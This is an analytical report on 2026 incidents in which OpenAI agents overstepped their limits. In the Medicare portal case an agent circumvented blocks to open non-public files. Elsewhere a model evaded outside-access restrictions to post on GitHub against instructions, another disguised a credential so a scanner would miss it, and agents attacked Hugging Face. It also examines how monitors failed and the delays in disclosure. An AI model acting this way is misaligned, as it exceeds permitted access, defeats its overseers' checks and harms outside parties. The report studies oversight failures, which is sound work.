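Australia's Medicare statistics portal lets researchers look up figures on public health spending. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent used it to research spending on medicines during an internal test. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. It opened non-public files and, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patients' records.

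Nobody noticed the intrusion until 11 August, 54 days after it happened, when OpenAI found it while reviewing its models' past activity for misconduct. The review followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days after finding the intrusion, which is twice the general limit for incident reports in the EU's AI Act, though the Act did not apply here. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

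OpenAI emailed the notice on 10 September to a public mailbox that normally receives reports of security weaknesses. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, reviewed it and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and criticised the delay and the choice of mailbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well.

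The government set up a taskforce and opened a forensic investigation. It is also considering whether OpenAI broke the law, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese told reporters that the inquiry would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

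A system that relies on victims to raise the alarm is most likely to miss small harms to victims with poor monitoring. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, noticed an attack by hundreds of agents within days. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the deputy prime minister called the impact of the intrusion there relatively small. The agent's operator had to find that intrusion by searching its own records.

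### Monitoring as a condition of renewed access

In the cases so far, OpenAI added monitoring after agents had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had let a limited number of staff use it, then removed the model's access entirely and later restored it with a monitor attached.

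In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the test's own instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly took the submission down, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's idea, including one by a competing company's AI.

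In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and said so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. A reviewer who read the whole sequence would easily have understood what the model was doing, but the scanner checked only one action at a time.

OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reads the entire sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small number of past cases of misconduct with the new safeguards in place, it caught considerably more of the misconduct than before and judged everything it missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

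That judgement is open to doubt, because one of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI also gives no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

The new monitor restricted the model more than the earlier arrangement had, but it let the model do more than it could during the suspension, because OpenAI was willing to restore access only with the monitor in place. A reporting requirement can likewise help Congress agree to grant a power. To tell whether the monitor gave the model more or less freedom, an observer would need to know what OpenAI would have done without it.

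Testing resumed on 7 July. The fixes OpenAI lists for the previous two days included no new monitoring, and agents were online again almost at once. In contrast, by 20 July OpenAI reported no serious evasion in several weeks of renewed access to the long-running model. The models and settings differed, so we can't credit the monitor with the whole difference. OpenAI's assurance also covered only the renewed access, not the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face, which ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses for its products.

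### Discovery times compared

| Case | Action | Discovery | Disclosure | Who noticed first | Records at the time | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access | From 12 May | About 26 May | August | OpenAI staff | Messages on the server | Nothing reported at the time |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Government told 10 September; public 24 September | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI's records of model activity | Taskforce, forensic investigation, plan to move data |
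| Takeover of the software server | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June; full extent on 5 July | August | OpenAI's monitor | Messages and server records | Server rebuilt; tests resumed on 7 July |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July; linked to OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | The victim's monitor | Transcripts, messages and security signals | Test blocked, research model stopped, monitoring extended |
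| OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July | Same day | August | OpenAI's monitor | Security alerts and system records | Test stopped, systems rebuilt |
| Public post on GitHub | Date not published | Soon afterwards | 20 July | Not stated | Model's actions and reasoning | Access suspended, later restored with a monitor |

Records existed in every case, so a rule that merely required OpenAI to keep logs would probably have prevented none of the incidents. The Medicare intrusion is the clearest example of records that nobody read in time. OpenAI must have had some record of what the agent did in June, because it found the intrusion in August, but nobody recognised the intrusion for 54 days. The Hugging Face attack is another example, at least on OpenAI's side. The agents began organising on a new message board on 8 July, but OpenAI did not start to work out what they were doing until the alert on 19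 July.

The earlier warnings failed for a different reason. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again on 27 June but did not shut it down. On 19 July, staff read the alert and stopped the test the same day. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate why staff had let the earlier run continue, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit.

The cases found by monitors have the shortest delays, but the table can't give a reliable average because it leaves out actions that nobody has discovered. The same table compiled on 1 August would have omitted the Medicare intrusion, which had happened six weeks earlier. That intrusion came to light only because a much larger attack prompted OpenAI to search its records. ITPro reports that OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misconduct by its agents in the week before the Medicare announcement, and a wider search might find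 more.

Six cases from one company are also weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. All come from training, tests or limited internal use, sometimes with safeguards deliberately switched off. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its commercial products and found that this could reduce its models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. That is OpenAI's own preliminary result, but it is a good reason not to apply the rates from these tests to ordinary customers' agents.

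Even the most independent account depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They say that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions, and that OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They also admit that, when editing the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.
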